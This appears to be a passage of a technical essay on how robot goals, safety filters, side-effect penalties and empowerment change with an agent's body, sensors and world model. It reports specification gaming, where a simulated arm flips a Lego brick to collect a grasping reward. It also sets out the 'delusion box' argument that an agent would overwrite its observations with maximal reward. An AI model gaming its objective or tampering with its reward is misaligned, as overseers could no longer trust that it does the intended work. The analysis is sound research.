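T(s, a) is again the state that action a leads to from state s. When V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid the obstacle. The same definition of h works for every arm because it covers whatever parts a body has, like the rule that scored jumping creatures by their lowest point.

V must depend on the body's dynamics, because a slow or awkward arm may be unable to escape from a position that another arm could leave easily. In AIRL this kind of dependence was a fault, because the reward kept the old body's dynamics and had no input showing that the body had changed. CrossSafe gives its network information about the current body, including the position, orientation and velocity of each segment of the arm. Its replacement actions specify joint movements, so different robots can avoid the same obstacle in different ways. Tabbara and colleagues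 argue that methods that try to make a robot's internal representation the same for all bodies are less suited to safety, because they can remove information the filter needs.

They tested the idea in simulation with five two-armed robots and five tasks, such as putting bread in a basket. In each scene they placed a drink carton in the robot's path and used a main controller that ignored it. They trained five filters, leaving out a different robot each time. The table gives the percentage of attempts with a collision:

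| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on this robot and others | Filter trained only on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 |

On average, the filter reduced collisions even on robots it hadn't trained with. The improvement on the Franka-Panda was small, but that robot has seven joints in each arm and the other four have six, so the filter had to control a joint that none of its training robots had. The filter made collisions more common on the Piper. Half the attempts with unfamiliar robots still ended in a collision, and the filter has no formal guarantee. It also lowered the task completion rate from 32.2 per cent to 23.7 per cent on familiar robots and 29.4 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

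The experiment gives only modest evidence of which facts about the body the filter needs. When Tabbara and colleagues removed their extra features, such as each segment's velocity, but kept the position of every segment, the average collision rate on unfamiliar robots was practically unchanged at 49.7 per cent. Another version received the positions of the hands but not of the other segments, and had collision rates of 50.4 per cent on familiar robots and 53.8 per cent on unfamiliar ones. It also used a different vision model, so the missing positions may not explain the whole difference. The example of the two elbows is a stronger argument for including those positions, since no filter that knows only where the hand is can tell the two arms apart.

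All five robots can share the goal of putting bread in a basket and the rule against touching the carton, but the actions that obey the rule differ from one arm to the next. A goal that stays the same across robots therefore needs limits on action that take the robot's body as an input.

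## Measures that change when the same states are described differently

An engineer can usually describe one state of the world in several ways, and some objectives score that state differently under each description. The score can therefore be wrong even when the robot, the object and the goal stay the same.

### Which point on the brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never produce a stack, so the researchers added smaller rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, alongside the reward of 1 for stacking it. The program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they described as "only possible if the arm is holding the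 brick".

While Popov and colleagues were designing the reward, an agent collected the grasping reward by flipping a brick over. They explain that the program had used the wrong reference point on the brick. DeepMind (2020) later identified that point as the bottom face. According to Krakovna, in *Specification gaming*, the agent got a fixed reward once this face was high enough, so it had no reason to lift the brick any further.

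For a made-up brick 4 centimetres tall, three ways of measuring its height give these results:

| Brick | Bottom face | Centre | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm |
| Held upright, 3 cm up | 3 cm | 5 cm | 3 cm |
| Upside down on the table | 4 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm |

As long as the brick stays upright, the measures differ only by a constant, and a designer can use any of them with a suitable threshold. This is no longer true when the brick turns over. The lowest point is the safest measure here, as it was for jumping creatures. Measuring the centre also works for this flip, but a long brick could raise its centre by standing on end.

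Flipping the brick required no new body or world model, so it is specification gaming. The fault appeared during development, and the finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starts. Krakovna suggests a fuller specification that requires the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. This rules out the flip but applies only to objects with a top and a bottom, so it would not cover a ball.

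### Miller's weather

The brick's bottom face and its centre are different places, but in 1974 the philosopher David Miller described a case in which two vocabularies express exactly the same facts and still produce opposite rankings.

He was answering Pavel Tichý, who wanted to measure how close a false theory comes to the truth. Tichý described the weather with three yes-or-no variables (hot, rainy and windy) and counted how many a theory got wrong. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Guess A, that it is cold, rainy and windy, has one error. Guess B, that it is cold, dry and still, has three.

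Miller kept "hot" and replaced the other two variables with "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan." Weather is Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither. Guess A describes cold, rainy and windy weather, which is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan. Guess B describes weather that is neither hot nor rainy nor windy, so it is both Minnesotan and Arizonan.

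| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Errors | Hot | Minnesotan | Arizonan | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | 0 | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Guess A | no | yes | yes | 1 | no | no | no | 3 |
| Guess B | no | no | no | 3 | no | yes | yes | 1 |

The translation loses no information, because each of the eight possible kinds of weather has exactly one description in each vocabulary. *Corroboration and uncertainty* (Eyre, 2024) lists all eight. The error count changes only for A and B, and this reverses their order.

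Miller's use of "if and only if" to define his words is not a good reason to reject them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definitions work equally well in the other direction. Someone who started with Miller's vocabulary could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", and "rainy" would then look like the contrived word.

The problem also affects numerical predictions. By Eyre's account, Miller (1975), in *The accuracy of predictions*, argued that a suitable change of variables can always reverse which of two numerical predictions is more accurate. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues more broadly that dependence on language is a problem for any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence.

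### Penalties that count changes

The same reversal can affect an agent's behaviour. Designers often want an agent to do its task without disturbing anything else, and one simple way they can encourage this is by subtracting a point for every variable the agent changes.

A robot that is penalized for each variable it changes has to turn off the heater in a room where the door and window are open. If the variables are the states of the heater, door and window, turning off the heater changes one variable, and closing the door and window as well changes three. The building's software could instead record whether the heater is on, whether the door setting matches the heater setting, and whether the window setting matches it, where open matches on and closed matches off. Turning off the heater alone then changes all three variables, but closing the door and window as well restores both matches,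 so only one variable changes. A robot trained with this version of the penalty would learn to close the door and window without being asked.

Everyday variables can cause the same problem. An engineer could describe two boxes on a floor by their two positions, or by the first box's position and the gap between the boxes. Moving only the first box changes one variable under the first description and two under the second, while moving both boxes the same distance in the same direction changes two and one. Both descriptions are natural, and engineers often use them together. Popov and colleagues gave their agent each brick's position and its distance from the gripper, so counting the variables that changed would count a single moved brick more than once.

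### What makes a variable natural

One reply is that "rainy" is a real feature of the weather and "Minnesotan" isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this view in which some properties "carve reality at the joints". David Armstrong, who defended the view, thought that developed science would reveal which properties do this.

The reply removes the symmetry between the vocabularies by treating some variables as natural, but you then need evidence about which variables those are, as well as about their values. Learning that it is raining gives you evidence that guess A is closer to the truth than guess B only if rain is one of the natural variables. The encyclopedia suggests that causal relations might provide evidence about which variables are natural.

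A causal test based on what single actions change depends on which controls the robot has. In the room, the heater switch changes one of the obvious variables but three of the software's, so the obvious ones look more basic, which seems right. But if the room had no heater switch, only a lever that works the heater, door and window together, pulling the lever would change three of the obvious variables and only one of the software's, so the software's would look more basic.

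For a penalty on side effects, natural variables would also have to be ones that people care about. Armstrong's approach could yield the masses and positions of particles. A robot that walks across a room moves an enormous number of air molecules, so a broken vase would add little to a penalty that counted them.

Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies express the same possibilities. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbours in his vocabulary, because they differ in one variable, but their translations are not neighbours in Miller's. If a possibility's neighbours are part of what makes it that possibility, the translation fails. But then people who used different vocabularies could no longer compare their theories at all, which is unacceptable for an engineer who needs to compare two software models of one room.

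Eyre's solution is to translate the uncertainties along with the variables. He turns hot, rainy and windy into numbers that are 1 for a typical yes and −1 for a typical no, and he scores a prediction by

penalty = δᵀ C⁻¹ δ.

Here δ is the list of differences between the prediction and the truth, and C is the covariance matrix, which gives the typical size of the error in each variable and how the errors are correlated. If the errors in heat, rain and wind are independent and each has a variance of 1, the penalty is 4 for guess A and 12 for guess B. The same errors are correlated in Miller's variables, but the penalties are still 4 and 12 when C is translated to match.

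However, Eyre acknowledges that other covariances reverse the result. If the errors are independent and equal in Miller's variables instead, A gets 12 and B gets 4. Choosing the matrix C therefore still requires deciding which variables are basic.

This is still progress, because people can estimate C from data. A designer could adapt it to side effects by recording how things in a building normally vary. Suppose each box's position has a variance of 1. If people move the boxes independently, moving one box by 2 units gets a penalty of 4 and moving both gets 8. If the boxes usually move together, with a correlation of 0.9, moving one box alone gets about 21 and moving both gets about 4.2. These penalties are the same whether the records list both positions or one position and the gap between the boxes. Under nonlinear changes of variable, the penalties match exactly only for small movements.

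The designer would then penalise what is unusual, whether or not it is harmful. If a tap has always dripped, repairing it would count as a large disturbance.

### Penalising lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a penalty that did not rely on a chosen list of features. Their penalty depends on which states the agent can still reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

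R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves,

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state the agent can never reach scores 0. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, in which the agent has done nothing:

relative reachability penalty = average over all states z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0).

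An older rule penalised an agent for making the baseline state unreachable. It gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, so an agent that had broken one vase received no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty when more states become unreachable. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, an agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the agent has a reason to take a slightly longer path and push the box somewhere it can still be moved.

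The choice of baseline also affects how the agent behaves. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. In one environment, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person, and agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both faults by comparing against what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. They tested the method in small grid worlds and do not present it as a complete solution.

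Renaming the variables doesn't change relative reachability, because the number of steps between two states doesn't depend on their names. In the room with the heater, both vocabularies give the same penalty. But the penalty does depend on the robot's controls. The table uses γ = 0.9 and compares the finished room with the room as it would have been had the robot done nothing. In one version, the robot has a separate switch for each of the three things. In the other, the lever replaces the heater switch.

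| Result | Three separate switches | Lever, door switch and window switch |
|---|---|---|
| Only the heater has changed | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| Heater, door and window have all changed | 0.068 | 0.045 |

With the lever, the robot needs three steps to turn off only the heater, because it has to pull the lever and then reopen the door and the window. Changing everything takes one step. The lever therefore reverses the ranking, as Miller's vocabulary did, although the room still has the same eight states.

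The measure also requires a list of states, and a more detailed list can change the result. Suppose a model records a vase and a jar only as intact or broken. There are then four states, and breaking either object makes half of them unreachable. If the model also records which of nine positions the intact vase is in, there are 20 states. Breaking the vase now makes 90 per cent of them unreachable, while breaking the jar still makes half unreachable. Breaking the vase counts for more only because the model describes the vase in more detail. These figures take γ as 1 and assume that the robot can move an intact vase freely.

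The baseline also includes an assumption about the agent's body. Krakovna and colleagues assume the agent has an action with the same effect as being switched off for one step. A wheeled robot on a level floor would stay put, but a flying robot would start to fall, so the penalty would compare its normal flight with a crash.

Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with attainable rewards in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their agent has a main reward and a set of auxiliary reward functions that it isn't trying to maximise. For each auxiliary function r, let V_r(s) be the most reward the agent could collect from state s if it started pursuing r. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation, the penalty is

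attainable utility penalty = average over r of |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|.

The measure counts gains as well as losses, so the agent has no incentive to accumulate abilities. Relative reachability is nearly a special case, with one auxiliary function for each state, but it ignores gains.

The auxiliary functions don't have to reflect what people want. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that randomly generated functions produced cautious but effective behaviour in grid worlds. This is an advantage over a list of natural variables, because the designer doesn't need to know which variables matter. But a random function must still be defined over some description of the world. If a designer draws a separate random number for each state in the model, a vase with nine recorded positions will again influence more of the rewards than a jar with one.

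*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses a different weakness, how the strength of the penalty is set. In Turner and colleagues' method, the designer fixes a multiplier λ in advance, and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. The newer method adjusts λ while the agent is running, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that give guarantees from limited data. The guarantee covers the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The method also accepts arbitrary scoring functions in place of the auxiliary values, so it may suit agents whose states nobody can list. Someone still has to choose the scoring functions and decide which outcomes count as undesirable. The original method also compares actions with a baseline action, so the agent must have one.

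### Empowerment

Another measure of options drops the list of states and the auxiliary rewards. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed scoring a situation by how much an agent's actions could affect what its sensors later register. They use mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable tells you about another. If A is a sequence of n actions and S is the sensor reading at the end, then

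empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions of A.

If the result of every action sequence is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. An agent that can produce eight different readings has 3 bits of empowerment, and one whose actions don't affect the reading has 0 bits.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argue that empowerment suits any robot, because the formula needs only the robot's actions, its sensors and a model connecting them. It contains no terms for specific body parts, such as a foot or a torso, so engineers wouldn't have to rewrite it whenever a robot's morphology changed. They cite simulations in which maximising empowerment balanced a pendulum, a double pendulum and a bicycle without any reward for staying upright. A fallen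 bicycle responds to fewer of its rider's actions, so falling lowers the score. A robot maximising empowerment likewise has a reason to avoid damage, since a broken robot can affect very little.

These are good examples of one formula working on different bodies, but they don't show that the formula produces any particular task behaviour. Salge and Polani intend it as a general motive that designers can combine with rewards for specific tasks.

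### Why relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged

Empowerment also survives changes of variable that would upset many other measures. For continuous readings, mutual information is

I(A; S) = average of log₂ [ p(a, s) / (p(a) p(s)) ],

where each p is a probability density. Suppose an engineer replaces the reading s with z = g(s), where g is smooth and gives every reading a different new label. Stretching a scale thins out the density, so p(s) becomes p(s)/|g′(s)|, where g′ is the slope of g. The joint density p(a, s) becomes p(a, s)/|g′(s)|. The same factor appears above and below the line and cancels. The mutual information is therefore the same for every distribution of actions, and so is its maximum.

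Differential entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a continuous variable is, lacks this protection. It is the average of −log₂ p(s), which has only one density in it, so nothing cancels:

entropy of z = entropy of s + average of log₂ |g′(s)|.

Changing metres to centimetres adds log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, to the entropy of a position. If it adds the same amount to every option, their ranking stays the same, but a nonlinear change of scale can reverse it. Suppose a designer rewards a 2-kilogram robot for varied movement, measured by differential entropy. This robot's kinetic energy in joules is the square of its speed in metres per second. The table compares two policies, each with speeds spread evenly over a range.

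| Range of speeds | Entropy of speed | Entropy of kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 m/s | 0 bits | −0.44 bits |
| 1 to 1.8 m/s | −0.32 bits | 1.14 bits |

The slower policy scores higher if the software records speed, and the faster one scores higher if the software records energy, even though each record can be calculated from the other.

Relabelling a sensor's readings preserves their noise and leaves the exact value of empowerment unchanged, but a new sensor has its own noise and may carry more or less information. Salge and Polani also describe a fast estimate of empowerment that assumes sensor readings depend linearly on actions, with equal, independent noise added to each sensor variable. Noise that is equal in one set of units may be unequal in another, so the estimate can change with the units even though the exact value doesn't.

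### The same grid with different moves

Empowerment depends strongly on the agent's actuators. Suppose a robot on a grid can stay where it is or move one square north, south, east or west, and has a sensor that gives its exact position. In the open it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

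If an engineer adds the four diagonal moves, the robot's empowerment in the open rises to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, even though the grid is unchanged and the robot hasn't done anything. The table also includes a robot that can only stay put or move diagonally, and a place where two one-square-wide corridors cross.

| Place | Four straight moves and staying | All eight moves and staying | Four diagonal moves and staying |
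|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 2.32 | 3.17 | 2.32 |
| Corner | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Corridor crossing | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |

Even the ranking of places by empowerment depends on the robot's body. The robot with straight moves has more empowerment at the crossing than in the corner, but the robot with diagonal moves has more in the corner, because walls block all four of its moves at the crossing.

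Klyubin and colleagues found a similar effect when they evolved actuators for a simulated agent. The agent moved on a grid with a signal source at the centre, and its sensor had 16 possible readings that gave a rough bearing to the source. With jumps of at most four squares in each direction, the best evolved actuators scored 4 bits over four steps at three starting places near the source, but only 2.807 bits (seven distinguishable readings) at three places further away. With longer jumps, the score rose to 4 bits at all six places, which was the most the sensor could register (log₂ 16 = 4).

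Salge and Polani want a measure that reflects the agent's body, which is clearly right for some purposes. Deep water gives a fish many options and a cat very few, so a measure meant to keep both alive should score it differently for each. But this dependence on the body is a problem for anyone who needs to compare bodies at a task. A co-design program that maximised empowerment could raise the score by adding moves, whether or not they were useful.

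### Choosing the sensors and the edge of the agent

The choice of sensors affects the score just as much. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with either the left or the right hand. The two actions have the same result if the agent senses only which page is visible, but different results if it also feels its hands. An agent that could turn one page forwards or one page back, with either hand, would have 1 bit of empowerment in the first case and 2 bits in the second. Relabelling the readings leaves the score unchanged if each reading keeps its own label, but merging or splitting readings changes it.

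Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control. Salge and Polani treat the choice of sensors as a less obvious parameter of the method, alongside the number of steps it looks ahead. The measure rewards only mobility when the agent has position sensors, but it can also reward access to different views when the agent has a camera. A designer who leaves out a sensor in effect decides that some differences in the world don't matter, much as they would when choosing which variables to include in a penalty.

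The designer also has to decide whether to count several bodies as one agent. Suppose one robot scores 1.58 bits in a corner and another scores 2.32 in the open. If the robot in the corner can force the other to swap places, it gains 0.74 bits as a separate agent. But if the designer treats the pair as one agent with two bodies, and the bodies are far enough apart not to block each other after the swap, their combined score stays at 3.90 bits.

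This decision matters more when a robot is meant to protect someone else's options. Salge and Polani propose that a robot should maximise the empowerment of the person it works with. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks the person's way but can't harm the robot, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam. They acknowledge that the robot has to identify the person and what the person can do and perceive.

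A mistake in that model could cause harm. If a programmer lists only leg movements as a person's actions, someone who can't walk has zero empowerment everywhere, so the robot's score doesn't drop when it moves their wheelchair out of reach. If the list includes arm movements, moving the wheelchair away lowers the score, because the person can no longer use their arms to cross the room.

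## Translating a utility function into a new world model

An engineer can recompute empowerment in any model that has actions and sensor readings. A goal about particular things in the world is harder to carry over, because the new model may not contain those things.

De Blanc's example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent starts with classical physics, in which temperature depends on how atoms move, so its programmers can write the utility function in terms of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't basic objects and may not be mentioned at all. The agent can no longer work out how good a state is, so it can't plan until it resolves this "ontological crisis".

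Keeping the old formula can fail without any such warning. In classical physics, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms, but in quantum physics the atoms of a solid keep some kinetic energy even at absolute zero. An agent that applied the classical formula to a block of copper at absolute zero would get a temperature of about 130 kelvin (by a standard approximation) instead of zero.

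### Goals about sensor readings

A utility function defined only over percepts, the agent's sensor readings, would still apply after any change of world model. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way, maximising the numbers that arrive on a reward channel.

De Blanc finds relying on a reward signal unsatisfactory. People build agents to change the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those changes. If a system outside the agent produces the signal, the agent may manipulate that system instead of making the changes.

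Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recounts a more exact version of this worry from Ring and Orseau. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any it likes, including a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The agent therefore prefers the box whenever

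p > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that earns 0.8 honestly will use the box once it is more than 83 per cent sure the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring. The argument applies to an agent capable enough to find and use such a box, but not to an ordinary thermostat, which has no way to alter its own input.

### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc wanted to keep the goal about the world, so he suggested that a programmer write the utility function for one model that people understand. Before anyone switches the agent on, software would translate that function into every other model the agent might adopt. His worked example has one old model, O₀, and one new model, O₁.

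The old and new world models are both finite state models. At each step the agent sends out a motor symbol, the model moves to a hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. For each motor symbol x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, with one column for each starting state. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

The translation relies on a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

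U₁(new state) = sum over old states of φ(old state | new state) × U₀(old state).

In shorter notation this is U∘φ.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. φ should be an exact match if the models have the same structure, and nearly exact if their structures are nearly the same. Renaming the states in something like Miller's weather vocabulary would therefore not change how φ matches them.

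To find φ, he adds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse. He then measures how well each model can simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back. In matrices, this prediction is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. Sensor predictions don't need translating back, because both models use the same sensor symbols, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

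Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the correct distribution and Q an approximation to it, then

D(P ‖ Q) = sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The divergence is 0 when Q is exactly right and infinite when Q gives no chance to something that P allows. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

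The formula printed in his paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms, but those products are undefined in his own example, where φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows. The sensor terms given here follow his explanation in words.

### A corridor with a fifth place

In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. Its sensor distinguishes the left end, the right end and everywhere else. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

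De Blanc thought the agent should still go to the right end. He would also accept the agent stopping one step short, "stretching plausibility a bit", since the corridor is longer than expected.

His program started from random numbers and kept making small changes that reduced the total divergence. Different runs stopped at different local optima, where no small change helped. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

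| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A goal that gives 1 point for a single old place and 0 for the rest becomes that place's row. The goal of standing at the right end becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so it carries over exactly. The goal of standing at old place 2 becomes (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), which gives 1 point for new place 2 and about half a point for the middle of the corridor.

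The sensor terms make the ends of the old and new models match. If φ matched new place 4 to the old right end, it would predict a "right end" reading where the new model predicts "neither end", and the divergence would be infinite. This rules out stopping one step short as an answer. The middle place splits because of the motor terms. If new place 3 matched old place 2 with certainty, a move left from there would lead to the left end in the old model but only to place 2 in the new one. As long as the ends match exactly, that divergence would also be infinite.

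The right end is an easy test, however, because it has its own sensor reading, and a goal of getting that reading would have survived the change without any map. The right answer is less obvious for old place 2, which no reading picks out. Someone who wanted the agent one step from the left wall would choose new place 2 alone, while someone who wanted it a third of the way along the corridor would choose a point between new places 2 and 3. We can't tell from the old model which of these the programmer meant, and φ gives a compromise.

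De Blanc also reports that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but the round trip recovers new places 2 and 4 with a probability of only 0.715 each, and the middle place with a probability of 0.276.

The search also stopped slightly short of the minimum. With natural logarithms, the published maps have a total divergence of about 6.9, while a symmetrical pair of maps has about 6.8. In this pair, new place 3 splits in half, and old places 2 and 3 each go to new place 3 with probability 0.29 and to the new place nearer their own end with probability 0.71. The two maps for this corridor contain 40 numbers between them. Two models with a million states each would need two trillion, and de Blanc says his method isn't tractable for large models.

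Another worry is that the translated utility might jump where the old one rose steadily. Suppose an agent thinks a line has 10 positions, each worth one point more than the last, and then learns that the line has 100. If φ maps each block of ten new positions to one old position, an agent moving up the line gains a point on every tenth step and nothing on the steps between.

A stochastic φ can avoid these jumps by shifting probability gradually from one old position to the next. In the corridor it partly does so. If the old positions are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, the new ones are worth 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, whereas even steps would give 1, 1.75, 2.5, 3.25 and 4. The criterion has no tendency to produce even steps because it doesn't include the utility function.

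For the same reason, the criterion gives no extra weight to the states that matter most to the goal. It adds up errors over all states, so parts of the world that the model describes in fine detail count for more, as the vase with nine recorded positions did. An agent that maximises U∘φ will also seek the highest-scoring states, even if φ has matched them badly. One such state could undo the benefit of thousands of good matches if it is easier to reach than the real goal. Later work on natural latents looks for concepts that different models should share, instead of matching models state by state.

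### When the sensors and motors change too

De Blanc's method relies on the agent keeping the same motor and sensor symbols. He didn't work out what would happen if the symbols changed, but the result follows from his matrices.

Suppose technicians move the corridor agent into a new body with two motor commands, P and Q, and three sensor readings, X, Y and Z. The agent isn't told what these correspond to in the old body. It explores the five places and learns that repeating P always leads to X, repeating Q always leads to Z, and everywhere in between gives Y. It could conclude that P means "left" and X means "left end", or equally that P means "right" and X means "right end".

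The two readings of the evidence fit equally well. Let J be the matrix that reverses the order of the four old places. Reversing the corridor turns right moves into left moves, so J T₀ᴿ J = T₀ᴸ. Take any maps φ and φ⁻¹ that the agent might use if P means "left". If P means "right", it can use Jφ and φ⁻¹J instead, and the old model's prediction for P becomes

(φ⁻¹J) T₀ᴿ (Jφ) = φ⁻¹ T₀ᴸ φ,

which is the same prediction as before. The calculation for Q is the same with left and right exchanged, and the sensor predictions agree for the same reason. In the other direction, when the new model simulates the old one, J only changes the order of the numbers that the criterion adds up. The total divergence is therefore identical, but the translated goals are not:

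| Goal in the old corridor | New goal if P means "left" | New goal if P means "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Right end | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Place 2 | (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0) |
| Either end | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

In this table, new place 1 is the end where the agent gets the reading X. An agent that picks the wrong match goes to the wrong end of the corridor and stays there, because its model fits the evidence as well as it would at the right end. The wrong match does no harm only if the goal is its own mirror image, such as standing at either end. In general, matching by structure alone cannot distinguish between goals that are related by a symmetry of the model.

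Knowing what one symbol means would let the agent tell which end is which. If it knows that P means "left", it can infer that X is the left end, and vice versa. The fixed symbols in de Blanc's method therefore provide this information as well as simplifying the mathematics. Engineers who replace a robot's sensors could provide it by running the old and new sensors side by side for a while, or by telling the robot where it is standing when they make the change.

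Most real places are less symmetrical than this corridor, which makes the correct match easier to identify, but a slight asymmetry may not be enough. Suppose the old and new corridors both have four places, and moves fail 5 per cent of the time to the right and 3 per cent to the left. The correct match has a total divergence of 0, and the mirror image has about 0.06. De Blanc's best run ended with a divergence about 0.09 higher than that of a better solution, so a search error of that size could outweigh the difference between the correct match and its mirror image.

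Fixed symbols don't remove every symmetry. In a ring of identical places with the same sensor reading everywhere, the agent can rotate its map by any number of places without changing the effect of "left" or "right". A goal of standing at place 3 could therefore be translated into a goal of standing at any place on the ring. An agent that remembered where it was when it changed models could avoid this, but the criterion doesn't use such memories.

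A similar ambiguity has turned up in experiments with simulated robots. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained one robot to imitate another without telling it which parts of the two bodies corresponded. Their method treats each robot's states and actions as points in a space, and rewards the learner for making the distances among its own points resemble those among the demonstrator's.

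If the demonstrator passes through speeds of 0, 2 and 5 metres per second, those speeds differ from one another by 2, 3 and 5. A learner moving backwards at the same speeds has the same differences. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, when the two robots' tasks are distance-preserving copies of each other, the method finds a best policy only up to a transformation that preserves distances.

The symmetry did no harm when the learner had to cross a mirror image of the demonstrator's maze, because every policy with the right distances also reached the goal. But when a two-legged walker learned from one demonstration by a running cheetah, it moved forwards or backwards depending on the random seed. Fickinger and colleagues note that trying several seeds will find a good policy, but someone still has to recognise which of the results is running the right way.

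### A goal written as a description

Hibbard proposed that designers describe what they care about and let the agent find it in whatever model it learns. The agent first infers a model from its actions and observations, choosing the program q with the highest value of

P(history | q) × 2^(−length of q),

which favours programs that are short and explain the history well. It then calculates utility from the model's variables. Since nobody knows in advance what those variables will be, the utility function contains a specification that software must match to something in the model. To refer to a particular person, for instance, designers might give a name, an address and some photographs.

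In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three on–off variables, s, r and v. The agent's two sensors show s and v, and the agent scores 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed". The readings usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two on–off variables have only four combinations, too few to represent a seven-step cycle, so the agent has to infer a third variable. The quoted description then refers to r.

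This agent can overwrite its own readings, as with the delusion box, but doing so would only make it worse at estimating r. In a second example, the utility depends on a variable that the agent observes and can predict three times out of four. The agent averages 0.875 if it keeps observing the variable and 0.5 if it overwrites its readings. If the utility depended on the reading instead of the variable, the agent could score 1 every time by overwriting. These are good answers to the delusion box, though Hibbard acknowledges that they are two examples, not a proof about agents in general.

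If nothing in the learned model matches the specification, the method fails, and the agent either stops working or keeps learning in case a match appears. The method is ambiguous if several things match. Hibbard accepts that the method won't work in arbitrary environments, but he expects it to work for agents in the physical world, because their designers know roughly what the world contains.

A change of sensors can break the match even if the world stays the same. If an engineer adds a sensor for r, the agent observes all three variables and the specification "not observed" matches none of them. If the sensor for v fails instead, the specification matches both r and v. "Not observed" describes the agent's body as much as the environment. A photograph of a person is similarly limited, because only an agent that can see can use it.

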